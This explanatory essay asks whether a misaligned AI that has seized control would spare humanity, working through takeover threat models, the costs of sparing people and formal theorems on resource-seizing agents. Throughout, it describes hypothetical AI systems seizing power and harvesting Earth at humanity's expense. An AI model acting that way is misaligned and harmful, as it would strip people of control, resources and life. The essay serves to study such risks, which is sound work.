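# Would a powerful agent that is indifferent to a group find it cheap to spare them?

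## The question and what decides it

Writers on the risks of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about what would happen to people if AI systems took control of the world. A common economic argument for survival is that an AI with no ill will toward people would leave them alive, because it would command the resources of the solar system and eventually of other stars, and people would need only a tiny share of those resources. The question is older than AI and arises wherever an agent can do as it likes with a weaker group and has no particular interest in that group's fate.

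A misaligned AI is one whose goals go against what its developers intended. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt uses "takeover" to mean that misaligned AIs that no human group controls seize effectively all power. He excludes cases where the AIs gain that power by trading with humans and largely keep their side of the deals. After such a takeover, people can no longer force the AIs to do anything, so human survival depends on what the AIs choose.

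### The argument and its missing step

The case for survival runs as follows:

1. The group needs only a tiny share of the resources that the agent controls.
2. Sparing the group, which means acting so that it survives, costs the agent only that share.
3. So the agent will spare the group.

*Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI towards Humanity and Implications for AGI Development* (2026) argues that keeping humans well would probably take a negligible amount of a sufficiently advanced AI's resources, and that the AI could easily get the energy and computing infrastructure it wants elsewhere, perhaps more easily in outer space.

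Steps 1 and 2 concern physics and engineering, and the best-known critics of the argument mostly grant them. Step 3 does not follow, because an agent that would lose little by sparing a group may still have no reason to spare them. The argument needs a further premise that the agent has such a reason and that it outweighs the loss.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) would kill everyone. The online supplement to their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has a section titled *To a powerful AI, wouldn't preserving humans be a negligible expense?* It uses an example to show that something can cost very little and you can still have no reason to do it. Keeping a pile of forty-one stones in your house would cost you almost nothing, but you almost certainly don't keep one. A footnote jokes that a reader might now do it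 to spite them. That reader would be doing it because they had gained a reason, not because the stones had become cheaper.

The supplement then applies the point to energy. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so 8 billion people need about 800 gigawatts, which is very little for an agent that can harvest stars. On Yudkowsky and Soares's account, the AI would still withhold it unless it preferred human survival, or something that follows from human survival, to everything else it could do with 800 gigawatts. An agent with a star's output has already powered its most valuable projects, so human survival only has to be worth more to it than the least valuable project it would have to drop. That project may be worth very little to the agent, but an agent that gets nothing from human survival will still prefer the project.

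Abundant resources elsewhere don't give an indifferent AI a reason to spare life on Earth. In *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023), Soares points out that an AI can harvest both the Sun and the living matter on Earth. Whether an indifferent AI harvests that living matter depends only on whether it holds more energy than the AI would use to extract it.

People on both sides agree that a powerful AI would have to care about people at least a little to spare them. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* (2025), a forum post whose author thinks survival is likely enough to plan around, describes keeping humanity alive as a small use of a dominant AI's resources, but adds that the outcome "crucially depends" on the AI being aligned enough with human interests not to allow extinction. In a 2023 podcast follow-up, *Transcript: Yudkowsky on Bankless follow-up Q&A*, Yudkowsky conceded that an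 AI would need to care about people only by "a very tiny fraction" to spare them. He thinks developers would find that fraction as hard to instil as full concern, but that is a separate dispute.

### The billionaire comparison

The best-known attack on step 3 is Yudkowsky's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024). It responds to a claim he found common among "e/accs", or effective accelerationists, who want AI development to go faster. They claimed that superintelligences will leave Earth alone because the solar system is so large. Suppose an AI builds a Dyson swarm, a large number of collectors around the Sun that together capture most of its light. Seen from the Sun, Earth covers about 4.5 ten-billionths of the sky, so leaving a gap for Earth's sunlight would reduce the energy the AI collects by that fraction. The same fraction of the $170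 billion owned by Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods billionaire, is $77.18. Yudkowsky argues that an AI would not spare Earth's sunlight merely because it has so much energy, just as Arnault does not send you $77.18 merely because he has $170 billion.

Yudkowsky rightly calls this a narrow analogy. He writes that Arnault could buy a $77 cookie if he wanted to, so whether he buys it depends almost entirely on whether he wants to. Yudkowsky does not deny that Arnault has done good, and he does not use the comparison as evidence that an AI would lack any wish to keep people alive, which he argues on other grounds. Random generosity would not make the purchase likely either, because at $77 each Arnault would run out of money before he had done three billion things, and there are far more possible things than that.

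Some commenters on the forum copy of *The Sun is big* objected to its use of Arnault as an example. He has given large sums to charity, so anyone who expected a man that rich to spare a little for the less fortunate would have been right. Others noted that humanity asks only to keep what it already has, and that there is only one Earth to ask for. One thought that Arnault would probably pay $77 to prevent the extinction of a harmless alien species.

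These are fair points about Arnault, but each assumes that he cares to some degree. He gives because he values the cause, and he would save the aliens because he would mind if they died out. If an agent gives no weight to the asker's survival, it makes no difference whether the asker wants a gift or wants to be left alone, because the agent gives up the same energy either way. So the comparison holds for an indifferent agent but doesn't apply to one that cares slightly. The replies tend to defend the second kind of agent, which Yudkowsky was not discussing.

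He acknowledges that his argument relies on at least one superintelligence wanting all the sunlight, rather than taking a few gigawatts and stopping. He briefly defends this by arguing that a company whose AI escaped to the woods with one solar panel and bothered nobody would count that as a failure and build another. The assumption matters because an agent with limited wants would lose nothing by leaving the sunlight it didn't want. But limited wants would not make people safe, since, as Greenblatt notes, an AI with no wish for fast growth might still kill people as a side effect of whatever else it did.

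### Three cases and a bookkeeping rule

The discussion under Soares's post shows how easily people confuse different cases. Soares asked what an AI would do if it were truly indifferent to humanity. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, replied that sparing people would take so few resources that even a tiny preference for or against their survival would matter more. Soares answered that his post covered only utter indifference. Carl Shulman, another researcher, then objected that even an AI without such preferences would have weak practical reasons to keep people around: trade, scientific interest, and uncertainty about how other powerful beings might react.

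Each of the three had a different agent in mind:

- **Strict indifference.** The agent gives the group's survival no weight as an end, for or against, and gains nothing from it.
- **Small concern.** The agent gives the group's survival some weight as an end, but a tiny share of everything it values.
- **No concern, but an instrumental reason.** The agent gives survival no weight as an end, but survival helps it with some other goal.

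*Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) gives an example of an instrumental reason to spare people. A purely acquisitive superintelligence that lives off human output does better over time by leaving people enough to stay productive than by taking everything. The paper adds that a patient AI that enslaved people would provide them with food, healthcare and education if that maximized what it could extract. This protection lasts only while people are useful, and it need not include freedom. Soares uses horses as an example of what can happen afterwards. Their numbers fell steeply once cars replaced them, and the remaining horses are kept because some people like them.

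A simple rule keeps these considerations apart. It is a piece of bookkeeping and predicts nothing until someone fills in the entries. The agent spares the group if

*concern + payment > cost share + threat*

with every term measured as a share of all that the agent values. Concern is the weight it gives to the group's survival as an end. Payment is whatever it gains by sparing them, whether the group or an outsider provides it. The cost share is the fraction of everything it could otherwise achieve that it gives up. Threat is what it expects to lose because the survivors might act against it, for instance by building a rival AI.

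Suppose sparing a group would take one billionth of an agent's resources, and no one offers the agent anything in return or threatens it. The agent spares the group only if its concern for them is greater than that share. An agent with zero concern does not spare them, and reducing the share to one trillionth changes nothing, because one trillionth is still greater than zero. If sparing them took no resources at all, the agent would have no preference, and the group's fate would be a matter of chance. An agent with a concern of one millionth would spare them, because its concern is a thousand times the one billionth required.

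That margin is large compared with what the agent gives up by sparing the group, but even a small risk from leaving them alive can outweigh its concern for them. Suppose there is a one in 100,000 chance that leaving them alive loses the agent everything it values. The expected loss is then ten millionths of that value, ten times the agent's concern for the group, so it no longer spares them. Concern can also be negative, since Christiano's point about tiny preferences covers a slight wish for people to be gone as well as a slight wish for them to live.

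The rule idealizes the agent by assuming that it acts on every small advantage. Greenblatt observes that people and organizations almost never serve priorities that are extremely small and need very few resources well when these differ from their other work, because arranging anything takes effort. He considers it plausible but unlikely that AIs would care slightly about people, know that they do, and never get around to helping.

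To count towards people's survival, the agent's concern must also be for their survival in a form they would recognize. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, another entry in the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AI that spends a millionth or a billionth of the universe's resources on "free people getting what they want". The AI might interpret those words in ways that few people would want, or edit the people to suit its other preferences.

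### Hume on creatures of inferior strength

David Hume's *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751) contains an older form of the question. In section III, Hume argues that justice, by which he chiefly means rules of property, exists because it is useful. To test this, he imagines a species of rational creatures living among humans, so much weaker in body and mind that they could never resist us or make us feel their resentment, whatever we did to them. He concludes that the laws of humanity would bind us to give them "gentle usage", but that justice would not restrain us. They could hold no rights or property against us and would have to give up at once whatever we wanted. Only our compassion and kindness would limit what we did to them.

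In the rule's terms, these creatures pose no threat and their masters lose nothing by taking whatever they have, so only concern could protect them. Hume assumes that human beings have some concern, but his own examples show how little he could rely on it. He says that animals are plainly in this position, and that Europeans' superiority tempted them to imagine that American Indians were too and to throw off the restraints of justice "and even of humanity".

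Hume also argues that justice belongs to the ordinary condition between abundance and extreme want, where goods are limited but work can increase them, and where people favor themselves but can see the advantage of fair dealing. If nature supplied everyone with more than the greediest could want, nobody would think of dividing goods into private property, just as people leave air and water in common. The rules also stop applying in extreme want. After a shipwreck people seize whatever will save them, and nobody expects a starving city under siege to respect property. War also suspends justice between the opposing sides.

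The argument that a powerful agent would give up little by sparing a group resembles Hume's case of abundance, with the Sun in place of air and water. But abundance makes taking pointless only when the taker already has all it wants, and an agent that can always use more energy never will. An agent in a race or a war is closer to Hume's shipwreck, because a small saving may decide the outcome.

### What counts as sparing

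Greenblatt ranks three forms of survival by the resources they would take. Preserving Earth as a habitat would take the most, but he guesses that even this would be less than a billionth of the AI's long-run resources. Keeping people physically alive in shelters while the planet becomes uninhabitable would take less. Keeping people only as uploads, minds copied from the brain and run on computers, would take the least, and he guesses it might be about a trillionth. He counts an upload as survival only if the person consents to it or would accept it on reflection, and otherwise as a death.

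The rule applies separately to each form of sparing, and an agent with a little concern has no reason to choose a form that uses more resources than its concern requires. An AI that valued living people but not their planet could boil the oceans and still keep everyone alive in a shelter. People could therefore lose nearly everything they now have even if the AI spared them.

In Greenblatt's account, the main drawback of sparing people is delay. He expects a takeover to lead to industrial expansion, a very fast growth of machines, energy use and construction that begins on Earth and continues into space, and keeping people alive would slow it somewhat. Delay means fewer resources because cosmic expansion steadily shrinks the reachable universe, the set of galaxies that a civilization leaving Earth now could still get to. Delay matters more to an agent with a high discount rate, which values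 outcomes much less the later they come. If avoiding a month's delay were worth more than a millionth of everything to such an agent, the concern of one millionth in the worked example would no longer be enough for it to spare people.

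## How much an AI would give up to spare humans

An AI might have to give up energy, matter and time to spare people. In a comment on *But why would the AI kill us?*, Paul Christiano guessed that killing people would gain an AI between one part in a billion and one part in a trillion of its resources. He noted that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year. He did not derive the range, but a few rough calculations give numbers of that size, and nearly all of what the AI would give up is time.

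### Sunlight

Seen from the Sun, Earth is a disc with a radius of 6,370 kilometers at a distance of 150 million kilometers. It catches a share of the Sun's light equal to the area of that disc divided by the area of a sphere at Earth's distance:

*πR² ÷ 4πd² = (R ÷ 2d)² = (6,370 ÷ 300,000,000)² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰*

Earth receives about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's output. Yudkowsky took this figure from an OpenAI language model and checked only its order of magnitude, but a geometric calculation gives the same result. The Sun radiates about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, so Earth receives about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts.

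Human bodies use about 800 gigawatts in total, or about 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ of the Sun's output. Keeping the whole planet lit takes roughly 200,000 times as much. The 800 gigawatts covers only the energy people get from food, and growing that food under lamps would take much more because most of the light is wasted. But even if feeding, cooling and housing people took a thousand times what their bodies use, the total would be about two trillionths of the Sun's output.

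Letting sunlight reach Earth is harder than the first figure suggests, because Earth moves. A collector at Mercury's distance from the Sun completes an orbit in 88 days and Earth takes 365, so a collector orbiting in Earth's plane passes between Earth and the Sun about every 116 days. An AI could turn each collector edge-on as it passed, so that the gap in the Dyson swarm followed Earth. Or it could leave out every collector that would ever get in the way, leaving an empty ring. If the Sun were a point of light, the ring would need to be only as wide as Earth looks from the Sun, and it would cover about 4 × 10⁻⁵ of the sphere, roughly 100,000 times the area of the moving gap.

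The Sun is 109 times as wide as Earth, however, so light from its edges reaches Earth at a slant. For light from the whole solar disc to reach Earth, a swarm at Mercury's distance would need a moving hole about 430,000 kilometers in radius, or 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ of the sphere's area. A permanent ring-shaped gap would take up about 0.7 percent. Nearly all the light passing through either opening would miss Earth, and the AI could catch it with more collectors farther out. So it would still give up only 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the energy, but it would have to build and steer a more complicated swarm.

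The AI would have to design its radiators, as well as its collectors, to keep Earth habitable. Unless it stores the energy it collects or sends it elsewhere, its machines turn that energy into heat and radiate it as infrared. A complete swarm inside Earth's orbit that radiated evenly in all directions would send Earth about as much energy in infrared as Earth now gets in sunlight. With the gap open, Earth would receive both. A planet's temperature rises with the fourth root of the energy it absorbs, so doubling that energy would raise Earth's temperature as seen from space from about 255 to about 303 kelvin, a warming of nearly 50°C. Extra water vapor in the hotter atmosphere, which this calculation leaves out, would add to the warming. The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* also says, without giving numbers, that the infrared would cook Earth unless the AI aimed it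 carefully.

An AI might also want the Sun's matter. *On Eating the Sun*, a forum post, argues that matter is more valuable than light because the energy in mass limits how much computing a machine can do. The post predicts that advanced AI will turn at least half of the Sun's mass-energy into machines and fuel, probably within 10,000 years. To keep Earth lit, such an AI would have to leave the Sun alone or replace its light, since leaving a gap for sunlight would not be enough. Lighting Earth at its present level for another five billion years would take about 3 × 10³⁴ joules. That is 1.5 × 10⁻¹³ of the Sun's mass-energy, or about 2 × 10⁻¹¹ of its mass if the AI could release energy only by fusing hydrogen. The AI would therefore give up far less by replacing the sunlight than by leaving the Sun alone.

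All these shares compare Earth with a single star. An AI that expected to settle other galaxies would compare Earth's needs with everything it could reach, which the philosopher Toby Ord (2021) puts at between 10²¹ and 10²³ stars in *The Edges of Our Universe*. Even the entire Sun is a negligible share of that. Such an AI could still lose time by sparing humans, because a slower start near the Sun would delay everything it does elsewhere.

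### The biosphere as fuel

In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares recalls that burning a square meter of biosphere yields about ten times the energy that sunlight delivers to it in a day. He warns that he had not redone the calculation for years.

His figure is about right for land. Living things contain about 550 billion tonnes of carbon, by a commonly used estimate. Burning dry plant matter releases about 38 million joules for each kilogram of carbon in it, so burning the whole biosphere would yield about 2 × 10²² joules. Almost all of that energy is on land, where it averages about 140 million joules per square meter. Sunlight delivers about 16 million joules per square meter to the surface on an average day, so the biosphere on land holds about nine days of sunlight. Averaged over the whole planet, including the oceans, the biosphere holds between two and three days of sunlight.

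The Sun emits that much energy in about 55 microseconds, so an AI with a finished swarm would gain almost nothing by burning the biosphere. An AI still confined to Earth would gain more. Ord estimates that humanity now uses about 12 trillion watts, and the biosphere's energy would meet that demand for more than 50 years. It would equal four to five months of power for an AI that already collected 1 percent of the sunlight falling on Earth. The incentive to burn the biosphere would therefore be greatest early on, when the AI had the least energy from other sources. Christiano treats the gain as negligible compared with the time the AI would lose by keeping Earth livable.

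### Why heat would matter before a Dyson swarm

The arithmetic supports Christiano's view that damage to Earth's climate from rapid industrial growth is a more important and more plausible danger than a Dyson swarm.

Earth absorbs about 1.2 × 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight and radiates the same amount back to space. Nearly all the energy that industry uses ends up as heat, and the planet warms until it radiates that heat too. Industry's current 12 trillion watts add about 0.01 percent to the heat from sunlight. An industry 100 times as large would add 1 percent and warm the planet by about 0.6°C, on top of any greenhouse warming. At 1,000 times today's size, the warming would be about 6°C, and at 10,000 times, nearly 50°C.

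If an AI's industry on Earth grew a thousandfold, which takes ten doublings, its heat would warm the planet by 6°C. That would take a decade if the industry doubled every year, and less than a year if it doubled every month. A swarm that blocked only 1 percent of the Sun's light would collect about 300 billion times humanity's present power, which is about 38 doublings from today. So industrial heat would make Earth dangerous to people some 28 doublings before the swarm noticeably dimmed the sunlight.

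The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* suggests that an AI would boil off the oceans to cool its computers. Heating and boiling all the seawater on Earth would absorb about 3.7 × 10²⁷ joules, nearly 200,000 times the energy in the biosphere. For an AI in a hurry, the planet is more useful for absorbing heat than as fuel. An AI that kept Earth livable would have to give up that cooling and limit its industry on the ground until it could grow in space.

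### How long the delay might be

Christiano guessed that keeping Earth livable would slow an AI down by more like a month than a year. Greenblatt, in his notes for Redwood Research, thinks keeping people physically alive would probably delay an AI by less than a month and very likely by less than a year. Neither shows a calculation, and Christiano says the answer depends heavily on how AI development unfolds.

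Suppose an AI with no interest in people would build 30 times more industry on Earth than a livable climate allows before moving into space. An AI that kept within that limit would start growing in space from a base one-thirtieth the size and need about five more doublings to catch up. It would lose five weeks if its industry doubled every week, or five days if it doubled every day. Five days is close to the "hours or days" that Christiano attributes to people who share the outlook of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky and Soares work. But if industry doubled only once a year, the AI would lose five years, well outside Greenblatt's range. Christiano's and Greenblatt's guesses therefore make sense only if growth is very fast or the move into space is easy.

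The move may be fairly easy, because an AI does not need Earth's matter to build a swarm. In *The far future of intelligent life*, Armstrong proposes taking Mercury apart instead. Half of Mercury's mass, spread over a sphere at Mercury's distance from the Sun, would form a layer about half a millimeter thick, which he considers plenty for a swarm made mostly of mirrors. Earth's main advantage is that an AI's first factories would already be there.

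### From delay to lost galaxies

Space is expanding, and the expansion is speeding up. Light that left Earth today could eventually reach galaxies that are now up to 16.5 billion light-years away, but nothing beyond them. Ord calculates that this distance shrinks by about one light-year every year, measured on a scale that discounts the expansion itself. Volume depends on the cube of the radius, so the share lost each year is three times the share by which the radius shrinks:

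*3 × (1 ÷ 16.5 billion) ≈ 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁰*

Ord rounds this to one part in five billion, or about three galaxies a year out of some 20 billion. *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization* (2022) uses slightly different measurements and gets a radius of 16.6 billion light-years, which implies almost the same yearly loss. In *Preliminary Notes on Colonizing the Universe* (2026), a blogger who says he is not a physicist estimates a similar loss of roughly one galaxy a year.

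A patient agent that delays by a month therefore loses about 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ of what it could reach, or a quarter of a galaxy on average. At the same rate, Christiano's range of one part in a trillion to one part in a billion corresponds to a delay of two days to five and a half years. His guess of about a month falls within that range.

Leaving Earth its sunlight would add almost nothing to the delay. Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, calculate that about six hours of the Sun's output could launch probes toward every galaxy within reach. Their smallest design carries a self-copying machine of 30 grams. If an AI left Earth its sunlight, collecting the same energy would take about ten microseconds longer. *Preliminary Notes on Colonizing the Universe* assumes much heavier probes, of about 50 tonnes, and trillions of launches to allow for losses on the way. By its figures,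 the launches would use about 0.1 percent of the Sun's output for a few thousand years, which equals about three years of its full output. Leaving Earth its sunlight would add about four hundredths of a second to those three years.

A patient AI might also have good reason to delay its first launch, because faster probes could reach more galaxies. The number it could reach depends on the cube of the probes' speed, so probes at 99 percent of the speed of light could reach about a third more galaxies than probes at 90 percent. An AI would have to wait more than a billion years to lose as many galaxies through delay. Ord points out that it would be worth delaying a year to make spacecraft even one part in five billion faster. An AI that planned to spend years designing probes before its first launch could keep people alive during that time and lose nothing, as long as sparing them didn't slow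 the design work.

Stars also burn fuel while an agent waits. A star like the Sun lasts about ten billion years, so each year it gives off roughly one ten-billionth of its lifetime light, similar to the fraction of galaxies lost each year. Ord argues that this would hardly matter to a civilization that could get energy directly from the mass of stars, for example by dropping matter into black holes, because stars give off less than a thousandth of their mass as light.

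### Earth, shelters or uploads

Greenblatt's guess of under a billionth for preserving Earth equals a delay of less than five and a half years, and the guess of about a trillionth for uploads equals about two days. The billionth is a generous upper bound, since the share would be only about a seventieth of that if preserving Earth delayed the AI by a month.

Greenblatt gives no separate figure for shelters. Running them would take little energy. At 10 kilowatts a person, 100 times what the body uses, eight billion people would need about 2 × 10⁻¹³ of the Sun's output. Building them would be a larger burden, because the AI would have to do it before the planet overheated, while its industry was still small. If sealed, cooled housing cost five years of today's average economic output per person, an industry 100 times the size of today's economy would need about 18 days of its full output to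 house everyone. An industry 1,000 times the size of today's economy would need about two days, but if its energy use had grown in step, its heat would already have warmed Earth by about 6°C. Waiting would reduce the share of output the AI had to spend on shelters, but it would put people in more danger. On these assumptions, shelters would take between one trillionth and ten trillionths of the resources a patient agent could reach.

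Storing human minds would take very little material. Armstrong and Sandberg use 100 terabytes as a reasonable estimate of the storage needed for the connections in a human brain. Diamond made from two kinds of carbon atom could in theory hold 5 × 10²² bits per gram, so copies of all eight billion people would fit in about 130 grams. At the density of DNA, they would weigh about seven kilograms. But a stored copy that nobody runs is not a surviving person, and nobody knows how much power running a faithful copy would take. The AI would also have to scan eight billion brains, which would probably take longer than storing the results.

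### What impatience does to the price

So far the agent has not minded when it gets what it wants, as long as it gets as much as possible in the end. An agent with a discount rate also loses value simply because things happen later. For short delays, the two losses add up:

*cost share of a delay ≈ (discount rate + 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁰) × delay in years*

At any ordinary discount rate, the second term is negligible. Economists often use rates of a few percent a year. At 5 percent a year, an agent that delays by a month loses about 0.4 percent of everything it values, nearly 300 million times what a patient agent loses. The table shows the longest delay an agent would accept if it had a concern of one millionth for people and no other reason to spare or kill them.

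| Yearly discount rate | Cost share of a month's delay | Longest delay the agent would accept |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ | about 5,500 years |
| 0.001 percent | 8 × 10⁻⁷ | about 5 weeks |
| 0.1 percent | 8 × 10⁻⁵ | about 9 hours |
| 5 percent | 4 × 10⁻³ | about 10 minutes |

So a patient agent with this tiny concern would wait thousands of years if it had to, while an equally concerned agent with a 5 percent discount rate would wait less than 15 minutes.

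An impatient agent would also give up a larger share of what it values by preserving Earth, even if doing so caused no delay. If it discounts the future at 5 percent a year, anything a century away counts for less than 1 percent of its value today, and galaxies millions of light-years away count for almost nothing. The agent would therefore care mostly about what it could do on Earth and near the Sun within a few decades, and Earth's matter makes up a much larger part of the resources available for that than of the reachable universe.

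Greenblatt names impatience as one of the main exceptions to his view that a tiny concern for humans would be enough. But he argues that most kinds of impatience also make a takeover less likely. An impatient AI gains less from power it will hold only later, and it is more likely to accept a deal with humans now. He adds that an AI might behave as if it had a high discount rate for other reasons. For example, an AI might see a 1 percent chance each year of losing everything until its probes have left. Until then, it would treat delay much as an agent with a 1 percent annual discount rate does. Competition between AIs can have a similar effect, because a month's delay may let a rival take a large part of the total.

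### Measurements and guesses

Scientists have measured the Sun's output, Earth's size and distance from the Sun, and the power a human body uses too accurately for any error to change the argument. The biomass estimate is less exact, but even if the true biomass were ten times larger, its energy would still be trivial compared with the Sun's.

The estimated yearly loss of galaxies depends on the standard model of cosmology, which Ord assumes. In that model, dark energy, an unknown form of energy that fills space, keeps the expansion of the universe accelerating. He says that researchers have estimated the model's parameters to within about 1 percent, but that some evidence casts doubt on the model itself. If the acceleration did not last, there might be no limit on what a civilization could reach, and a patient agent might lose no galaxies by waiting.

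The one-month delay is a guess, and so is the speed of industrial growth behind it. A patient agent with a concern of one millionth would still spare people if the true delay were more than 60,000 times longer. With a 5 percent discount rate, the same concern would be enough only if the delay were thousands of times shorter. Knowing how patient the AI was would therefore help much more in predicting whether it would spare people than better engineering estimates of the delay would, but no physical measurement can show how patient it is.

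## What formal models say about an agent with no concern for the group

A strictly indifferent AI has no reason to give up even a trillionth of its resources to spare people. Several researchers have built mathematical models of such agents, and we can use these to check whether the size of the rest of the universe could ever help the group.

### Harvesting both

In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares argues that an AI can harvest both the Sun and Earth's living matter. He is replying to people who expect it to mine asteroids instead, because Earth has so little energy compared with everything else. A simple example shows why Earth's small share of the energy doesn't protect anyone.

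Suppose harvesting the Sun yields a million units of energy and uses up 1,000, while harvesting Earth's living matter yields 10 units and uses up 4. The table also shows what happens if the Sun is 1,000 times richer.

| What the agent harvests | Net energy if the Sun yields a million units | Net energy if the Sun yields a billion units |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| Living matter only | 6 | 6 |
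| Sun only | 999,000 | 999,999,000 |
| Both | 999,006 | 999,999,006 |

Harvesting the living matter adds six units in either case. If the Sun yields *S* and uses up *a*, and the living matter yields *E* and uses up *b*, then

*(S − a) + (E − b) > S − a exactly when E > b*

The Sun's yield appears on both sides of the comparison, so it cancels out. If harvesting the living matter used 12 units instead of 4, the agent would leave it alone even if there were no Sun.

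If an agent had only enough machines to harvest either the Sun or Earth, it would start with the Sun, which yields far more. But this would only delay the harvest on Earth, because the Sun would soon provide the energy to build more machines.

The example treats the two sources, sunlight and living matter, as separate, which makes people look safer than they would be. Soares notes that an AI that took all the sunlight would kill people even if it never touched the living matter.

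### A model of regions and resources

Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) turned this reasoning into theorems in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*. They were replying in part to the physicist Frank Tipler, who had claimed that resources are so plentiful that powerful agents will leave humanity alone.

The model divides the universe into a finite number of regions. At every time step, the agent chooses an action in each region, and the region's next state depends only on its present state and that action. The agent divides a stock of resources among the regions, and the resources it assigns to a region determine what it can do there. An action may use up resources, return them or produce more. Resources include energy, matter, technology and the means of space travel. Doing nothing requires no resources, so the agent always has that option.

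When the agent stops, it gives the final state of each region a score and adds up the scores:

*U = U₁(s₁) + U₂(s₂) + … + Uₙ(sₙ)*

The agent follows whichever feasible plan has the highest total score. It is indifferent to a region if it gives that region the same score whatever happens there. Suppose it is indifferent to *h*, the region where people live.

The theorems rely on what Benson-Tilsen and Soares call a "cheap lunch", a series of actions in one region that returns everything the agent puts in and at some point yields something extra. Their example is building solar panels, which take a lot of energy to make but eventually return that energy.

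The first theorem covers cases where taking resources from *h* requires only resources that the agent's best plan doesn't use elsewhere. At least one equally good plan then takes resources from *h*, so an indifferent agent might take them or leave them.

The second theorem is stronger. Let *u* be the highest total the agent could reach in all the other regions without any resources from *h*. If a cheap lunch in *h* would let it carry out a plan worth more than *u* in those regions, then every best plan takes resources from *h*. This is because the agent's score for *h* is fixed, so plans differ only in what they score elsewhere. A plan that takes nothing from *h* scores at most *u* elsewhere, so the plan that uses the cheap lunch beats it. The theorem holds however large *u* is, provided that resources from *h* would let the agent exceed it.

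A third theorem covers an agent with some concern for *h*. If the state of *h* can change the agent's total score by at most *c*, the agent still takes the resources whenever taking them would raise its score elsewhere by more than *c*.

The theorems are consistent with an indifferent agent taking nothing from *h*. Extraction might use up as much as it yields, or the agent might need the extraction equipment for more valuable work. It might also have no use for more resources because everything it values elsewhere is already as good as it can be. Benson-Tilsen and Soares find it implausible that Earth's resources would not be worth extracting, because humans have so easily gained a surplus from them.

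The second theorem is weaker than its use in arguments about extinction suggests. It proves only that the agent takes something from *h*, which could be a single load of ore. People also wouldn't necessarily be safe in a region from which the agent takes nothing, because an indifferent agent might wreck the region for no gain.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares use a toy example, the Bit Universe, to show how an agent might strip a region completely. Each region is a row of bits, and each bit is 1, 0 or X. The agent wants as many 1s as possible outside region *h*. It can burn a 1 or a 0, which gives it one unit of energy and turns the bit into a permanent X. It can also use one unit of energy to turn a 0 into a 1.

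Suppose *h* has four bits and the rest of the universe has ten, six of which are 0. An agent that left *h* alone could burn three of the 0s and use the energy to turn the other three into 1s, for a total of seven 1s. If it burned all four bits in *h*, it could turn four 0s into 1s, then burn one of the last two 0s to convert the other, for a total of nine. So burning *h* gains the agent two 1s, and it would still gain exactly two if the rest of the universe had six million 0s.

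The agent loses interest in *h* only when it has no 0s left to convert. In this example, a larger universe is worse for *h* because it gives the agent more uses for the energy.

If the agent wants 1s in *h* too, it turns many of the bits there into 1s and burns nearly all the others, because it values 1s. An agent that valued the existing pattern of bits in *h* enough would preserve it.

### Agents that stop wanting more

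The second theorem applies only if the agent has a use for extra resources. Many people have limited wants, which raises the question of whether an indifferent agent with limited wants would be safe.

An agent has diminishing returns if each extra unit of energy is worth less to it than the one before. Suppose the value it gets from energy is the natural logarithm of the amount it has. In the two-source example, the six units from living matter then add about six millionths to that value for an agent with the smaller Sun and about six billionths for an agent with the larger one. An indifferent agent takes them in both cases, because both gains are greater than zero.

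A larger Sun can help people if the agent has some concern for them. If the agent values their survival at one ten-millionth on the same scale, it kills them with the smaller Sun and spares them with the larger one. Without diminishing returns, the six units would always be worth six, so an agent that valued people's survival at one unit would kill them however large the Sun was. This assumes that the agent's concern is a fixed amount. If it is instead a fixed share of everything the agent values, it grows with the agent's wealth, and a larger Sun helps even without diminishing returns.

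Bounded utility means there is a limit to how much any outcome can be worth to the agent. In a critique of Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model, *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad (2024) suggests bounded utility and risk aversion as ways to make an agent less willing to strip one region for the benefit of another. If the agent's utility gets ever closer to the limit without reaching it, the result is the same as with diminishing returns. Earth's resources are worth very little to an indifferent agent, but it still takes them.

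If the agent can reach the limit, the Sun may be large enough to get it there, and Earth's resources would then be worth nothing to it. But that holds only if the agent is certain it has succeeded. An agent that wanted exactly a million paperclips could always use more matter to recount or guard them. Risk aversion could strengthen that motive, since reserves protect against bad luck. Thorstad's suggestions would therefore work much better for an agent with a little concern than for one with none.

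A satisficing agent accepts any plan that is good enough. Suppose that means any plan yielding at least 500,000 units. With the smaller Sun in the table, harvesting the Sun alone is enough. If the Sun yielded a net 499,995 units, the agent would need the living matter as well. So a large enough Sun helps even if the agent has no concern for people, because it makes a plan that spares them acceptable. But harvesting both is also acceptable, and the agent has no preference between the two plans, so it takes whichever it finds first.

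In *The Sun is big*, Yudkowsky replies that satisficing is unstable. A satisficer accepts any good-enough plan, and one such plan is to build a maximizer, an agent that always looks for the best possible outcome. He compares the satisficer to a very lazy person who can create hard-working genies, and who may find that creating them takes the least effort. Benson-Tilsen and Soares make the same point in passing.

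This reply shows that a satisficer could build a maximizer, but not that it would. Collecting half the Sun's light is also good enough, and may be easier. The satisficer would also have to give the maximizer the right goals, a problem human developers face with AI, and a maximizer with the wrong goals might take the satisficer's resources. The reply is more persuasive over long periods, because the agent may never be able to undo the decision to build a maximizer. If a satisficer had a 1 percent chance of building one each year, it would have about a 63 percent chance of doing so within a century. Satisficing therefore offers lasting protection only if the agent has some reason not to build a maximizer.

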